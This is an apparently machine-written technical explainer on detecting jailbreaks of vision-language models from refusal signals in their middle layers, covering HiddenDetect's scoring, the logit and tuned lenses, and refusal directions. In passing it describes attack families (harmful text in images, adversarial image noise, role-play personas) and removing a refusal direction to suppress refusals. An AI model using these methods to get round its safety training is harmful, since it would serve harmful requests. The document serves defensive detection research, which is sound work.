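# Detecting multimodal jailbreaks from refusal signals in the intermediate layers of vision-language models

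## Vision-language models, jailbreaks and reading the layers before the output

A vision-language model (VLM), which many papers call a large vision-language model (LVLM), is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input designed to make the model answer such a request anyway, and adding an image often makes jailbreaking easier. In one group of defences, a detector checks the values computed in the model's middle layers for traces of a refusal and flags the input before the model produces any text.

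*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of an unsafe input that pairs an image of a numbered list with a typed request for detailed content for each step. The list's items are blank, but its heading promises methods for setting up a secret and illegal surveillance system. Without the image, the request is harmless. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, answered 95.2% of prompts of this type. The available layer readings come from a different model, its successor LLaVA-1.6. In that model's middle layers, the state from which the answer will come can match words such as "sorry" and "illegal" more closely for such a prompt than for an ordinary question, though the match tends to weaken again towards the output.

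### From picture to first word

Most VLMs have an image encoder, a projector and a language model, the three parts described in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors. The projector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for text. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token also becomes a vector. The language model's layers then process the image and text vectors together as one sequence.

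Developers usually build a vision-language model (VLM) by taking a language model that already has safety training and teaching it to use images. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* that the standard version of this second round of training contains few toxic examples and no extra safety tuning. Any tendency the finished VLM has to refuse therefore comes mostly from the language model's safety training on text.

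A layer is one stage in a stack of similar stages, 28 of them in a model like Qwen2.5-7B. The vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Each layer updates the hidden states in two ways: a feed-forward network transforms every position separately, and attention moves information between positions. An attention head is one of several parallel units that do the moving. For a given position it computes a weight for each position it has access to, and it returns a weighted average of what those positions hold. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, which leaves out the feed-forward part, a layer adds the outputs $a$ of its $H$ heads to the incoming vector $x$:

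$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} O_l^h a_l^h$$

Here $l$ is the layer number, and the matrix $O_l^h$ converts the output of head $h$ to the size of $x$. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so hidden states from neighbouring layers stay broadly comparable.

Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the last-token position of the prompt is the only one that can combine information from the whole image and the whole text. The model also produces the first word of its answer from this position. For both reasons, nearly every method in this field takes its measurements there. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector for jailbreaks in text and images, is typical. It runs the model once over the input, collects the hidden states of selected layers at the last-token position, and classifies the input as malicious or benign without generating any text.

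These detectors need access to the model's internals, which is why Xu and colleagues left GPT-4V out of their study. Almost all the evidence on the detectors comes from models whose weights anyone can download.

### The logit lens

The model multiplies the last layer's hidden state by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer. This ranks the tokens the model would predict if it decoded at that layer.

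*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a workshop for philosophy students. One participant typed a string of pairs (man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress) that ended with an unfinished "pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Anyone who had read only the intermediate layers would have predicted the wrong word, though they would have learned something about the associations the network computed.

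Lincroft and colleagues warn that the lens does not show what the model will output or what information it uses internally. Later layers can overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked word. To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to intervene, for example by replacing a hidden state with one from a different prompt and checking whether the output changes.

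Work on text-only models shows that lens readings can differ from the outcome for refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traced 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, all of which began "I'm sorry, but I". At the position where the model wrote "sorry", that word never ranked first before block 22 of 28, and by block 23 it ranked first in all 17. According to the paper, this does not show where the model decides to refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) looked at reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In their deep layers, openers such as "Okay" rose towards the top of the ranking and refusal words sank whether or not the model ended up refusing, so a weak refusal signal near the output is a poor guide to how such a model will answer.

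A linear probe, the usual alternative to the lens, is a simple classifier trained on hidden states, so it can pick up distinctions that do not correspond to any word. As with the lens, its reading does not determine whether the model refuses. *SafeDepth* (2026) trained a probe at every layer and found that the one at layer 16 strongly identified certain prompts as harmful. Yet changing a single later processing decision turned some refusals of those same prompts into harmful answers.

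### Earlier work on text-only models

Researchers looked for refusal inside text models before applying the idea to images. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues traced refusal in these models to a single direction in their hidden states. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) describes this direction as a vector that captures the dominant difference between activations for harmful and safe prompts. Removing it from the hidden states suppresses refusals, and amplifying it induces them. This direction differs from HiddenDetect's refusal vector, which is a list of marked words in the vocabulary.

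Also in 2024, Shen Li and colleagues investigated which layers matter for safety. Their test, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, scales the weights of a range of layers and counts how many harmless questions containing dangerous-sounding words the model then rejects. Layers that change the count are the ones that matter. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) came closest to the later image detectors. It decoded intermediate hidden states into words and sorted them into positive, neutral and negative lists, with "sorry", "cannot", "illegal" and "unfortunately" among the negative words. It also found that weak classifiers could use the hidden states of Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B to separate ethical from unethical inputs with high accuracy.

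The single direction now looks like a simplification. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, needed about five directions to capture safety on text inputs in recent VLMs. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual text model and separated two signals that are often both called "refusal". The difference between harmful and harmless prompts was weak and peaked in the middle of the network, around layer 9. The change that accompanied an actual refusal grew towards the late layers and was almost at a right angle to the first difference (the cosine between them never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction). If VLMs work the same way, a detector based on refusal words and one based on harm measure different quantities.

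### Attacks and test sets

Attacks on VLMs fall into a few families. In the simplest, the attacker writes the harmful request into the image as text, as in the surveillance example, and keeps the typed prompt harmless-looking. In another, the attacker uses an image generator to produce a picture of the harmful subject and then asks about the picture. In a more technical family, the attacker uses the model's gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the output, to add noise to an image until the model complies. The image can still look ordinary to a person. Text-only jailbreaks, such as appeals to urgency and role-play personas that supposedly have no rules, also work on VLMs.

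The success of these attacks depends heavily on the model's age, so the 95.2% for LLaVA-1.5 can't be assumed to hold for current systems. Li and colleagues tested ten newer open VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters, pairing each image with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. When the image contained harmful text, the models refused between 61.7% and 100% of the time. When it contained a harmful picture instead, refusals ranged from 10.4% (GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking) to 93.4% (Qwen3.5-9B). The prompts and scoring differ from those of Wang and colleagues, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the newer models clearly refuse written text in images far more often, though several still often fail to refuse harmful pictures.

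Most detector papers draw on the same few test sets:

- MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 unsafe questions in 13 scenarios. With its different image versions (text in the image, a generated picture, or both) it comes to 5,040 examples, all of them harmful.
- FigStep puts harmful instructions into images as text. It too contains only harmful prompts.
- VLGuard mixes harmful and benign images with matching questions, and the harm can lie in either the image or the text.
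- XSTest is text only, with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Its purpose is to catch models that refuse too much.
- MM-Vet is an ordinary capability benchmark that covers skills such as recognising objects, reading text in images and doing mathematics. Researchers use it as the benign set.

A detector also needs to be tested on benign inputs, which neither MM-SafetyBench nor FigStep supplies, so Jiang and colleagues took their safe image prompts from MM-Vet. The harmful and benign prompts in such a test differ in style and layout as well as in harm, and a detector could score well by detecting either the harm or the differences in style and layout.

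### How to read the scores

Papers in this area often report three metrics. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful inputs that the model answers. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that a detector flags. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful input higher than a random benign one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

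Suppose a detector scores four harmful inputs at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five benign ones at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Without the detector, the model refuses the harmful input at 0.8 and answers the other three, so the ASR is 75%. If the detector blocks every input that scores above 0.5, only the harmful input at 0.3 still gets an answer, and the ASR falls to 25%. The detector also blocks the benign input at 0.7, so the FPR is one in five, or 20%. The harmful input scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of one harmful and one benign input, so the AUROC is 0.85.

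Moving the threshold to 0.75 reduces the FPR to zero, but the detector then misses half of the harmful inputs. The AUROC stays at 0.85 because it does not depend on the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but less useful for deciding whether to deploy one. Real traffic is mostly benign, and if 10 in 10,000 inputs are harmful, a detector with an FPR of 1% raises about 100 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones.

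Papers calculate the ASR differently. Wang and colleagues search each response for refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if they find none. A confused or irrelevant reply therefore counts as a success, which can raise the rate, particularly for weak models. Li and colleagues have GPT-4o label each response as a refusal or as compliance, which catches refusals that use none of the standard phrases.

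## How a hidden state becomes a refusal score

HiddenDetect also relies on a list of refusal words, but it compares them with each layer's logit-lens output instead of the finished reply. This gives each layer a refusal score $F_l$, which is high when the listed words have larger logits than most of the vocabulary. The calculation needs no training, but its results depend on the choice of words, and some properties of logits make scores from different layers hard to compare.

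### Choosing the words

Jiang and colleagues build the refusal token set in two stages. They first give the model image-text pairs with harmful visual content, such as a picture of a weapon with the question "How to assemble this?", and collect the replies. The most frequent refusal-related tokens in the replies, including "sorry", "unable" and "cannot", form the initial set.

They then expand the set with tokens decoded from the model's hidden states. At the last-token position, they apply the logit lens to every layer and take the five tokens with the highest logits. They add any refusal-related tokens that are not already in the set, and repeat the process until they find few new ones. The set can therefore include tokens that never appear in a reply. The paper describes no automatic test for whether a token is refusal-related, so presumably a person decides.

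The finished set defines the refusal vector $r$, which has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. An entry is 1 if its token is in the set and 0 if it isn't, so all tokens in the set count equally.

The published list has 20 entries, and many have little to do with refusing. Six express regret ("sorry", "Sorry", "sadly", "shame", "unfortunate" and "unfortunately") and four give a warning ("alarm", "caution", "warning" and "shouldn", the start of "shouldn't"). Eight describe crime, danger or offensive content: "crim", "criminal", "illegal", "conspiracy", "dangerous", "deadly", "harmful" and "explicit". The other two, "contrary" and "Subject", are hard to classify. The list omits "cannot" and "unable", although the paper's text mentions them. Fragments such as "crim" depend on how a model splits words into tokens, so a model that splits them differently needs its own list.

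The topic words could cause false alarms. A harmless question about criminal law might raise the logits of "criminal" and "illegal", making the detector more likely to flag it. But a list of apologies alone would probably miss some refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* checked seven models' replies to text prompts for opening phrases typical of refusals, some of them learned separately for each model. This check missed 715 of 8,512 refusals. Of those, 188 opened by objecting to the request, for example as illegal or unethical, without apologising or explicitly declining.

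Topic words also make the score harder to interpret, because language models can represent harm and refusal separately, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports. HiddenDetect's list contains words for both, so a high $F_l$ doesn't show that the model was close to refusing. This may help a jailbreak detector, since the most important inputs to flag are harmful ones that the model is about to answer.

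The list also leaves out the words that most refusals start with. The hidden state at the last-token position determines the first word of the reply, and in many models a refusal starts with "I" or "As". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two text-only models on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. "I" opened 99.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. For Qwen3-8B, "I" or "As" opened 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other replies. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) took a direction in the hidden states that separates refusals from made-up answers and passed it through the output matrix. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as".

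In a reply that begins "I'm sorry", the word "sorry" is typically the third token. A high logit for "sorry" before the reply starts therefore means that the model associates the word with the prompt, but not necessarily that "sorry" will be the next token.

### From logits to a score

Let $x_l$ be the hidden state at the last-token position after layer $l$, and $W$ the output matrix. The logit lens gives a vector of logits $h_l = W x_l$, with one entry per token. The refusal score is the cosine similarity between these logits and the refusal vector:

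$$F_l = \cos(h_l, r) = \frac{h_l \cdot r}{\|h_l\|\,\|r\|}$$

Because $r$ contains only ones and zeros, the numerator is the sum of the refusal tokens' logits. The denominator includes the norm of the logit vector, so every token in the vocabulary affects the score, including words that have nothing to do with the prompt.

Suppose the vocabulary has six tokens and the first two are refusal tokens, so that $r = (1,1,0,0,0,0)$ and its length is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The table shows the scores for three sets of logits, along with the combined probability of the two refusal tokens under the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities.

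| Logits | Sum of refusal logits | Length of logit vector | $F_l$ | Probability of a refusal token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 7 | 5.10 | 0.97 | 93% |
| (1, 1, 4, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 4.80 | 0.29 | 8% |
| (6, 5, 3, 2, 2, 2) | 11 | 9.06 | 0.86 | 93% |

The bottom row is the top row with 2 added to every logit. Adding a constant doesn't change the softmax, so a model that stopped at this layer would choose its next word with the same probabilities. The cosine still falls from 0.97 to 0.86. Adding 2 to every logit in the middle row raises its cosine from 0.29 to 0.47. With both rows shifted, the difference between the two prompts shrinks from 0.68 to 0.39.

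The reason is easier to see if the score is written another way. With $K$ refusal tokens in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

$$F_l = \sqrt{\frac{K}{V}} \times \frac{\text{mean logit of the refusal tokens}}{\text{root mean square of all the logits}}$$

As the constant grows, it dominates both averages, so their ratio approaches 1 and every prompt's score approaches $\sqrt{K/V}$. This limit is 0.58 in the example, but only 0.025 with 20 refusal tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000. Scores in a real vocabulary should generally be much smaller than those in the table. If all 20 refusal tokens had a logit of 10 and the others were spread around zero with a standard deviation of 2, the score would be about 0.12.

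Ordinary training does little to control this constant, because the softmax removes it, and it can differ from one layer to the next. A higher $F_l$ at layer 20 than at layer 10 could therefore mean that refusal words have become more prominent, or only that the constant has changed. Comparing harmful and harmless prompts at the same layer is safer, but the size of the difference still depends on the constant. This matters because Jiang and colleagues choose their detector's layers by comparing these differences.

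Subtracting the average logit from every entry before taking the cosine would solve the problem. In the example, the top and bottom rows would then both score 0.78. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) instead subtracts the logit of a benign word such as "banana" from that of a dangerous word such as "bomb", which cancels any constant shared by the two logits. The paper also describes an optional correction for common words, which can rank highly in a lens reading regardless of the prompt.

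Multiplying all the logits by a positive number changes the probabilities but not the cosine. The logits (1, 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0, 0) also score 0.97, but the refusal tokens' combined probability is only 53%. This insensitivity to scale helps where hidden states only grow longer from layer to layer, but it means that $F_l$ doesn't measure how strongly the model favours a refusal word.

Models normalise the last hidden state before multiplying it by the output matrix. Training fits the matrix to normalised states, so *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) applies the same step to intermediate layers before reading them. HiddenDetect's published formula leaves it out. In many current models, normalisation divides the vector by its size and then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. The division doesn't change a cosine similarity, but the weights do, so scores computed with and without normalisation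 aren't interchangeable.

*Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (2025), a study of VLM jailbreaks, uses a related score. It computes the cosine with each refusal word separately, then averages over the words and over all layers. This gives every layer equal weight, including early ones where the lens may produce mostly noise.

### The change from one layer to the next

Xu and colleagues had already used the logit lens on VLMs to look for the layer where refusal begins. Their measure tracks how much each word's probability changes between neighbouring layers. They convert the logits at layer $j$ into probabilities $P_j$ and compute, for each token $t$,

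$$D_j(t) = \log \frac{P_j(t)}{P_{j-1}(t)}$$

The algorithm starts at layer 2 and finds the token with the largest $D_j$ at each layer. It stops at the first layer where that token belongs to a set of apology words such as "sorry" and "apologize". Xu and colleagues take this to be the layer where the safety mechanism activates. If no layer qualifies, the algorithm returns −1.

If "sorry" is the first token in the earlier six-token vocabulary, and the logits are (1, 1, 4, 2, 1, 0) at layer 5 and (4, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0) at layer 6, the probability of "sorry" rises from 3.8% to 67.9%. Its $D_6$ is 2.88, the largest of the six tokens, so the algorithm returns layer 6 unless an earlier layer qualified. Adding a constant to all the logits of either layer wouldn't change the result.

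Written out in logits, the measure becomes

$$D_j(t) = h_j(t) - h_{j-1}(t) - c_j$$

where $c_j$ is the same for every token. The winner is therefore the token whose logit rose the most. Since Xu and colleagues' formula multiplies the hidden states by $W$ without normalising them, the rise in the logits is $W$ applied to whatever layer $j$ added to the hidden state. In effect, the algorithm finds the first layer whose own contribution favours an apology over every other word.

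"Sorry" can still be very unlikely at that layer. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% gives a $D_j$ of 2.3, while a rise from 20% to 60% gives only 1.1. The algorithm also doesn't check whether the rise lasts, so a brief early rise counts as much as the start of a steady one.

The prompt is a more serious concern. Xu and colleagues tell the model to answer "Sorry but I cannot..." if the input is toxic. This makes refusals more likely to start with an apology, which suits a measurement at the last-token position. But the layer they find may be where the model follows an instruction about wording, and the model may refuse at a different layer when it isn't told to. Having "Sorry" in the prompt might also make the word more likely regardless of the input. Their analysis also covers toxic texts that the models refused, not successful jailbreaks.

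Xu and colleagues tested their result by having GPT-4o mark the toxic words in each text, then blocking the model's attention to those words in five layers at a time. Refusals fell the most when they blocked it in the layers the algorithm picked. This is good evidence that the model uses information about the toxic words in those layers. It is weaker evidence that the refusal is settled at the first layer to favour "sorry", because later layers could still reverse it.

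### Projection on a refusal direction

A refusal direction lies in the space of hidden states and needs no list of words. Epifantsev and colleagues calculate one for each layer by averaging the hidden states of prompts that the model refused and subtracting the average for prompts that it answered:

$$d_l = \text{mean}_{\text{refused}}(x_l) - \text{mean}_{\text{answered}}(x_l)$$

The score for a new prompt is $\cos(x_l, d_l)$.

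The numerator of HiddenDetect's score, $(W x_l) \cdot r$, equals $x_l \cdot (W^\top r)$, so it also projects the hidden state onto a direction, the sum of the output-matrix rows for the 20 listed words. This direction is the same at every layer. A refusal direction is computed from examples and can differ between layers, so it can capture a signal that doesn't correspond to any listed word.

According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Arditi and colleagues showed the effects of adding and removing the refusal direction in 13 chat models, which kept their general abilities after the removal. This is stronger evidence that refusal directions affect behaviour than Jiang and colleagues' cosine measurement, which involves no such intervention.

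However, the direction depends on which prompts are compared. *Revisiting JBShield* compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, whereas Epifantsev and colleagues compare refused prompts with answered ones. For ordinary requests, the harmful prompts are mostly the refused ones, so the two comparisons form similar groups. But a successful jailbreak is both harmful and answered, so it falls on opposite sides of the two comparisons. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues note that existing methods identify refusals in the output from preset phrases or by manual review. Their own method chooses the direction and the layer from similarities between activations, without using the output text.

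Projections can also respond to details unrelated to harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the last token of the instruction explained between 19% and 57% of the variance in projections at layer 13, depending on the model. Two prompts could therefore get different scores largely because they end in different words. The paper also computed a logit-lens score, which correlated at 0.71 to 0.94 with the same score at the model's output, so it was fairly close to an early version of the output score.

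A direction may also transfer poorly to new kinds of prompt. Epifantsev and colleagues derived theirs from BeaverTails, a general safety dataset, and applied it to questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, questions that the model usually refused had a cosine of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the direction, compared with about 0.34 for harmful reference prompts and 0.03 for benign ones. When the same questions were multiple-choice and the model was told to reply with a single letter, the cosine fell to between 0.035 and 0.038, close to the benign level. A detector with a threshold halfway between the two reference groups would have missed the questions in both forms.

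### Correcting the lens

Intermediate layers don't have to store information in the form that the output matrix expects. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that this makes logit-lens readings poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, and restricts its own analysis to the last ten. The tuned lens addresses the problem by training a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$:

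$$p_l = \text{softmax}\big(W \,\text{norm}(A_l x_l + b_l)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the model's final normalisation. Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ until the probabilities $p_l$ match those of the final layer as closely as possible, while the model stays unchanged.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced the tuned lens after finding the logit lens unreliable on the BLOOM and GPT-Neo model families. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens produced interpretable output before layer 21, but the logit lens did not. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that a learned linear lens similarly raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 5–8% to 30–36%.

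The correction can also change where a computation seems to start. The same paper traced how a model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". With the logit lens, the relevant activity appeared only in layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, it appeared six layers earlier, although "worst" still became the top prediction only in the final layers. Researchers who report the layer where a refusal signal emerges therefore need to specify which lens they used.

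Unlike HiddenDetect, the tuned lens needs training data, which should resemble the prompts under study. Epifantsev and colleagues trained one lens on open-ended questions and another on multiple-choice questions. A VLM would presumably need image-text prompts. *Silent Dissent* (2026) uses a related correction, the Jacobian lens, which replaces $A_l$ with a matrix of the average effects that small changes at layer $l$ have on the final hidden state. The available lens for one model, Gemma, came from the version without instruction tuning, so the authors fitted a new one to the instruction-tuned model using 100 text sequences. Visual training also changes a language model, so a lens fitted before that training may need refitting too.

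The tuned lens has a disadvantage for jailbreak detection because it learns to predict the model's final output. In a successful jailbreak, that output is an answer, so an accurate tuned lens might show an answer even in layers that still contain the signs of refusal HiddenDetect is meant to detect. A cruder lens could be more useful, but testing this would require a direct comparison on the same jailbreaks.

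### Readings and decisions

Some researchers use lens readings to find where a model's answer becomes fixed. *The Hard Decision Layer* describes the logit lens as a way to identify key decision points in a model's reasoning. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) is as cautious as Lincroft and colleagues. It treats a high lens score as evidence of what a hidden state represents, not of what the model uses.

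A low score can be just as misleading. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. The lens showed almost no difference between two types of jet in the first layers and a large one in the next block, which would suggest that this block alone distinguishes them. The paper calls this conclusion premature, because the final classifier was trained on the output of the last blocks, not on that of the early layers. Similarly, a VLM may already have detected the harm in its early layers even if $F_l$ is low there.

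In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, a linear classifier applied to the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted whether each of seven models would refuse, with an AUROC between 0.992 and 0.996. The outcome was therefore largely predictable before the model began its response. In Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier for ten categories of harm reached an average AUROC of 0.903 at the first block and improved only to 0.937 at the best block.

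A classifier's accuracy at a layer doesn't show whether the decision happens there either. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) trained classifiers on the hidden states of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. They were 100% accurate at all 32 layers, but changing the hidden states along the axis under study had by far its clearest effect at layer 5.

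Even when applied to the same model, Epifantsev and colleagues' methods point to different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the refusal opener under the tuned lens rose gradually from layer 11 to layer 25, whereas the cosine with the refusal direction peaked at layer 11. In Qwen3-8B, the probability rose from layer 16 to layer 35, and the cosine peaked at layer 16.

A detector only needs scores that reliably differ between harmful and benign inputs, whether or not they show where the decision to refuse happens. $F_l$ could provide such scores even if the model never used the refusal words that $F_l$ measures. Explaining why a jailbreak succeeds requires more, such as evidence that changing the hidden states at a given layer changes whether the model refuses.

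## Where in the network the signal rises and where it fades

In LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has 32 layers, HiddenDetect's refusal score separates harmful from harmless prompts most clearly around layers 22 to 24 and poorly at the output. Studies that measure the hidden states directly find the best layers nearer the middle, and one from 2026 finds that refusal grows through the last layers. These studies measure different quantities, which explains much of the disagreement.

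### The gap between unsafe and safe prompts

Jiang and colleagues run a few unsafe prompts and a few safe ones through the model. At each layer they average the refusal scores of each group and take the difference:

$$F'_l = F_{\text{unsafe},l} - F_{\text{safe},l}$$

They find that $F'$ tends to rise in the middle layers and fall towards the end. It is above zero in many layers past the early ones, so they use a stricter test to choose layers for the detector. The test takes the last layer, number $L-1$, as its baseline:

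$$s = \min\{l : F'_l > F'_{L-1}\}, \qquad e = \max\{l : F'_l > F'_{L-1}\}$$

The detector then uses every layer from $s$ to $e$. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, whose layers run from 0 to 31, these safety-aware layers are 16 to 29.

The table shows how the rule works in an invented model with eight layers.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prompts | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
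| Unsafe prompts | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| $F'$ | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The gap at the last layer is 0.02. Layers 3 to 6 exceed it, so $s$ is 3 and $e$ is 6. The last layer can never qualify, because its gap can't exceed itself. If the gap kept growing up to the output, no layer would qualify and the rule would give no range. The rule therefore assumes that the signal fades, and the evidence for that has to come from the curve of $F'$.

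In this example, the unsafe prompts score highest at the last layer even though the gap peaks at layer 4, because the safe prompts' scores also rise. Something similar seems to happen in LLaVA-1.6-7B. Jiang and colleagues plotted FigStep prompts and harmless MM-Vet prompts by how far their logits pointed along the refusal vector. The two groups overlapped in the early layers, the harmful prompts had started to move towards refusal by layer 10, and the groups were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24. At the final layer the projections were higher, yet many harmful prompts scored below harmless ones. (The paper also states that harmless prompts have the stronger refusal projections in layers 22 to 24. This contradicts the rest of its account and may be a slip.)

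The range of 16 to 29 is based on only six unsafe and six safe prompts, so each prompt makes up a sixth of its group's average. Each group has four prompts with images and two without. The unsafe text prompts are an urgent plea for help with manipulating medical records and a long role-play about a chatbot with no ethics. The safe text prompts ask for a birthday cake recipe and a description of a bunny in a field. The unsafe and safe prompts differ in length and style as well as in harm, and $F'$ could reflect any of these differences.

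Jiang and colleagues suggest that the middle layers detect harm while combining image and text, and that later layers dilute the signal as the model balances safety against giving a relevant answer. They don't test either idea. In LLaVA, image and text vectors pass through all the layers together, so there is no separate stage for combining them.

A simpler explanation is that the word list leaves out "I", the first word of most refusals. The last layers prepare the first word of the reply, so the score could fall near the output even when the model goes on to refuse the prompt.

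### Scaling the weights

To check that layers 16 to 29 affect refusals, Jiang and colleagues applied Shen Li and colleagues' weight-scaling test to LLaVA-1.6-7B, with factors of 1.1 and 1.2. They paired every harmless but dangerous-sounding query with the same harmless image and a request for a "safe and helpful" response.

Layers 16 to 29 influence how readily the model refuses. The unmodified model rejected 33 queries. Scaling these layers by 1.1 raised the number to 47, and scaling them by 1.2 raised it to 49, almost half more than the unmodified model.

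Jiang and colleagues scaled no layers outside 16 to 29, so their test doesn't show that these layers matter more than others. Scaling layers 2 to 15 might have had the same effect. The test also doesn't show that layers 16 to 29 recognise harm, because all the queries were harmless and every additional rejection was a mistake. Scaling also changes everything else the layers compute, so the extra rejections may not come from a stronger version of the signal that $F_l$ measures.

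Jiang and colleagues also scaled each half of the range separately. Layers 16 to 22 raised the count to 40 and 39 at the two factors, and layers 23 to 29 raised it to 43 and 44. The later half had the larger effect, although most of it lies beyond the layers where harmful and harmless prompts are furthest apart. A layer can apparently influence refusals strongly after the gap has started to close, but the evidence is weak because the difference is only three to five queries in one model.

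### A later peak for jailbreaks with images

The signal fades when the gap between harmful and harmless prompts narrows. Jiang and colleagues also report a delay, meaning that the score for harmful prompts peaks at a later layer. Either could occur without the other.

Jiang and colleagues traced $F_l$ for four kinds of harmful query: a direct request in text, a direct request with a matching generated picture, a text jailbreak, and a jailbreak with a generated picture. Both kinds of direct request scored higher than the jailbreaks throughout the network. The jailbreaks scored particularly low in the early and middle layers and peaked closer to the output, and those with a picture peaked latest. Attacks also succeeded more often when the peak came later. Jiang and colleagues call this correlation strong, but they give no coefficient and base it on only four kinds of query.

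A picture alone doesn't seem to cause the delay, since the direct requests with matching pictures kept a strong score. Jiang and colleagues propose that the model must first combine a jailbreak's picture and text into something equivalent to a direct request, and that this extra step delays the refusal signal. The curves fit this explanation, but they also fit one that involves no delay.

Suppose every prompt's score includes a general upward trend, like that of the safe prompts in the table, and harm adds the gap $F'$ on top. If harm adds twice the gap shown, the total score peaks at layer 4 with 0.15. If it adds half the gap, the total peaks at layer 7 with 0.09. Harm's contribution differs only in size and is largest at layer 4 in both cases, but the weaker signal appears to peak three layers later.

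Jiang and colleagues find that jailbreaks reduce the overall strength of the signal, so weakening alone could explain some or all of the delay. Subtracting the score of a comparable harmless prompt at each layer before looking for the peak would help separate the weakening from the delay. Their additional comparison subtracts the scores of indirect harmful prompts from those of direct ones, which shows how much strength the jailbreaks lose at each layer but doesn't remove a trend that harmless prompts share.

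### Separation in the hidden states

Wang and colleagues looked for a separation between harmful and harmless inputs without using refusal words. They plotted the last-token hidden states of MiniGPT-v2-7B with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. The harmful inputs came from MM-SafetyBench, VLGuard and FigStep, and the harmless ones from MM-Vet and two sets of ordinary visual questions, COCO-VQA and ScienceQA. Harmful and harmless inputs were mixed in the early layers, formed separate clusters around layer 15, and mixed again in the deeper layers.

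They then applied the logit lens to each layer and measured what share of the top five tokens were readable words. This share fluctuated at first, then rose steadily after layer 15 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-v2-7B, and after layer 18 in Qwen-VL-7B. In a further test, the average hidden states for an image and for a text with the same content tended to become more similar with depth.

Wang and colleagues use these results and an analysis of attention heads to divide the network into three stages. Early layers make an initial classification of the input's safety, middle layers build a representation of its meaning, and late layers turn that representation into words. On this account, the model is vulnerable because it classifies the input's safety before it has processed the meaning, and because its answer then fails to reflect that meaning.

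The t-SNE maps are weak evidence for the last step. Two groups can overlap on a two-dimensional map and still be easy to separate in the original vectors, which have thousands of dimensions. If hidden states in the late layers cluster by the word the model is about to write, a harmful and a harmless prompt that both lead to "The" will appear close together on the map, even if their vectors still differ in a way that reflects harm.

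The rise in readable words is also partly due to the logit lens, which is less reliable in earlier layers. This may explain why HiddenDetect's separation peaks later than the separation on the maps, even if the hidden states already distinguish harmful from harmless inputs by layer 15.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) replaces visual inspection with three measurements. For each layer, it compares the last-token hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts using:

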